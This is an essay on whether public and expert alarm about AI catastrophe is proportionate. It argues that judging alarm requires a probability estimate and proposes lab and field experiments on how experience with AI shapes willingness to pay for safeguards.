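Experts and the public don't seem far apart on what to do about AI. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In Politico's September poll, 48% of Americans favoured a pause. The questions were different, though, and agreement with experts doesn't make the public's response proportionate if the experts have misjudged the risk.

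### The same concern at two probabilities

The gap is a difference between two responses to the same risk. To judge whether either response is excessive, we have to compare it with the probability of the harm, which the gap doesn't measure.

Suppose a country would pay at most $100 billion for measures that removed all risk of an AI catastrophe over the next ten years, and that it values the damage from such a catastrophe at $100 trillion. If every dollar counts equally, the country is giving the catastrophe a decision weight of:

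$100 billion / $100 trillion = 1/1,000

If the true chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is $1 billion. The country would be willing to pay 100 times that, so its concern is too high. If the true chance is 1 in 20, the expected loss is $5 trillion. The country would pay only a fiftieth of that, so its concern is far too low. Its citizens feel the same worry and give pollsters the same answers in both cases.

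Correcting for the gap would not change whether alarm is too high or too low. Suppose reading descriptions had tripled the country's decision weight, which would otherwise have been 1 in 3,000. That lower weight would still be 33 times too high if the true chance is 1 in 100,000, and 150 times too low if it is 1 in 20. These two probabilities differ by a factor of 5,000, far more than any plausible correction for how people learned about the risk. Even among the middle half of AI researchers, estimates range from 1% to 25%, a factor of 25.

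The dollar figures are invented, and a cautious country could reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster it might not recover from. That would change the point at which concern becomes excessive, but judging whether concern had passed that point would still require a probability for the disaster.

Knowing about a bias does not necessarily tell people which way to adjust. Agar and Vilaça distinguish worry that changes because of new evidence from worry that changes for some other reason, such as a popular film. Someone who discovers that her fear of AI comes entirely from *Terminator* should reconsider it, but after looking at the evidence she might find that she had been worrying the right amount. Agar and Vilaça acknowledge that a film with no new evidence could improve the public's response to climate change if people had been worrying too little before they saw it.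 They think Skynet has had the opposite effect on worry about AI, but they do not estimate how likely an unfriendly superintelligence is. Without that estimate, they can show that some of the worry has a bad cause, but not that there is too much of it.

Overweighting can also lead to good decisions. Hertwig and Wulff give the example of second-hand smoke, which caused about 7,300 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States. Some 58 million people were exposed, so the yearly risk was roughly 1 in 8,000 per person. People who read about this risk may give it too much weight and then support limits on where others can smoke, which Hertwig and Wulff consider desirable. Whether a policy is worthwhile depends on how much harm it prevents and what it costs, even if its supporters exaggerate the danger.

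Research on the gap is more useful to someone who already trusts an estimate of the risk. A minister who believes the risk is 2% can ask whether she is spending as if it were 6%, or ignoring it because nothing has gone wrong since she took office.

### A direct experiment

Researchers would need a small catastrophe with a known probability, and a safe system that people use first, to test the two arguments properly. Participants could earn money with a computer assistant that sorts documents. After 100 safe rounds with a basic version, each would have £20 and would have to switch to a more powerful one. This version would earn more, but it would have a 5% chance of wiping out everyone's money and ending the session. Each person could pay for a safeguard that protected their £20. The fair price would be £1, which is the expected loss (5% of £20).

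Four groups would correspond to Hertwig and Wulff's four states of knowledge. One group would read about the 5% risk and receive the £20 without using the basic version. Another would use the basic version without reading about the risk. A third would do both, and a fourth would do neither. If the overreaction argument is right, people who only read about the risk should offer well over £1 for the safeguard. If the neglect argument is right, people who have also used the basic version should offer less than £1 and less than those who only read about the risk.

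The most important comparison would be within the group that did both. The experimenters would truthfully tell half of these people that the two versions run on the same software, and the other half that the versions are unrelated. If people feel reassured only when the software is the same, they are using their safe record sensibly. Equal reassurance in both halves would be the evidence that the neglect argument currently lacks.

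Some participants could read two conflicting estimates, such as 1% and 25%, instead of the true 5%, to imitate disagreement among experts. The basic version could sometimes make a visible mistake that costs 20p, to imitate the recent incidents. The experimenters could also let people switch the powerful version off, and show only half of them what it would have done next. Those who can't see this may stay cautious long after a scare, as in the hot-stove effect.

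Asking people to estimate the risk may draw their attention to it, so a separate group of participants should give the estimates. The safeguard could also be placed in a menu that participants aren't told about. The share who open it would show how many think of the danger without a prompt, which can't be measured by offering them insurance.

The average gap in free sampling was about 10 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, such as 50% versus 40% of people buying the safeguard at £1, the researchers would need about 385 people in each group. The basic design would therefore need more than 1,500 people, and the variations would need many more.

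Losing £20 is very different from dying, so a field experiment should accompany the laboratory one. Researchers could recruit adults who don't use AI and give a random half of them free access and regular tasks to do with it for six months. All participants would then divide £20 of real money between themselves and a campaign for stricter AI safety rules. Both groups would have seen the same news, so any reliable difference in what they gave would come from using AI. The users might give less just because they had come to like AI, so the researchers should also ask how much each person would mind losing access to it.
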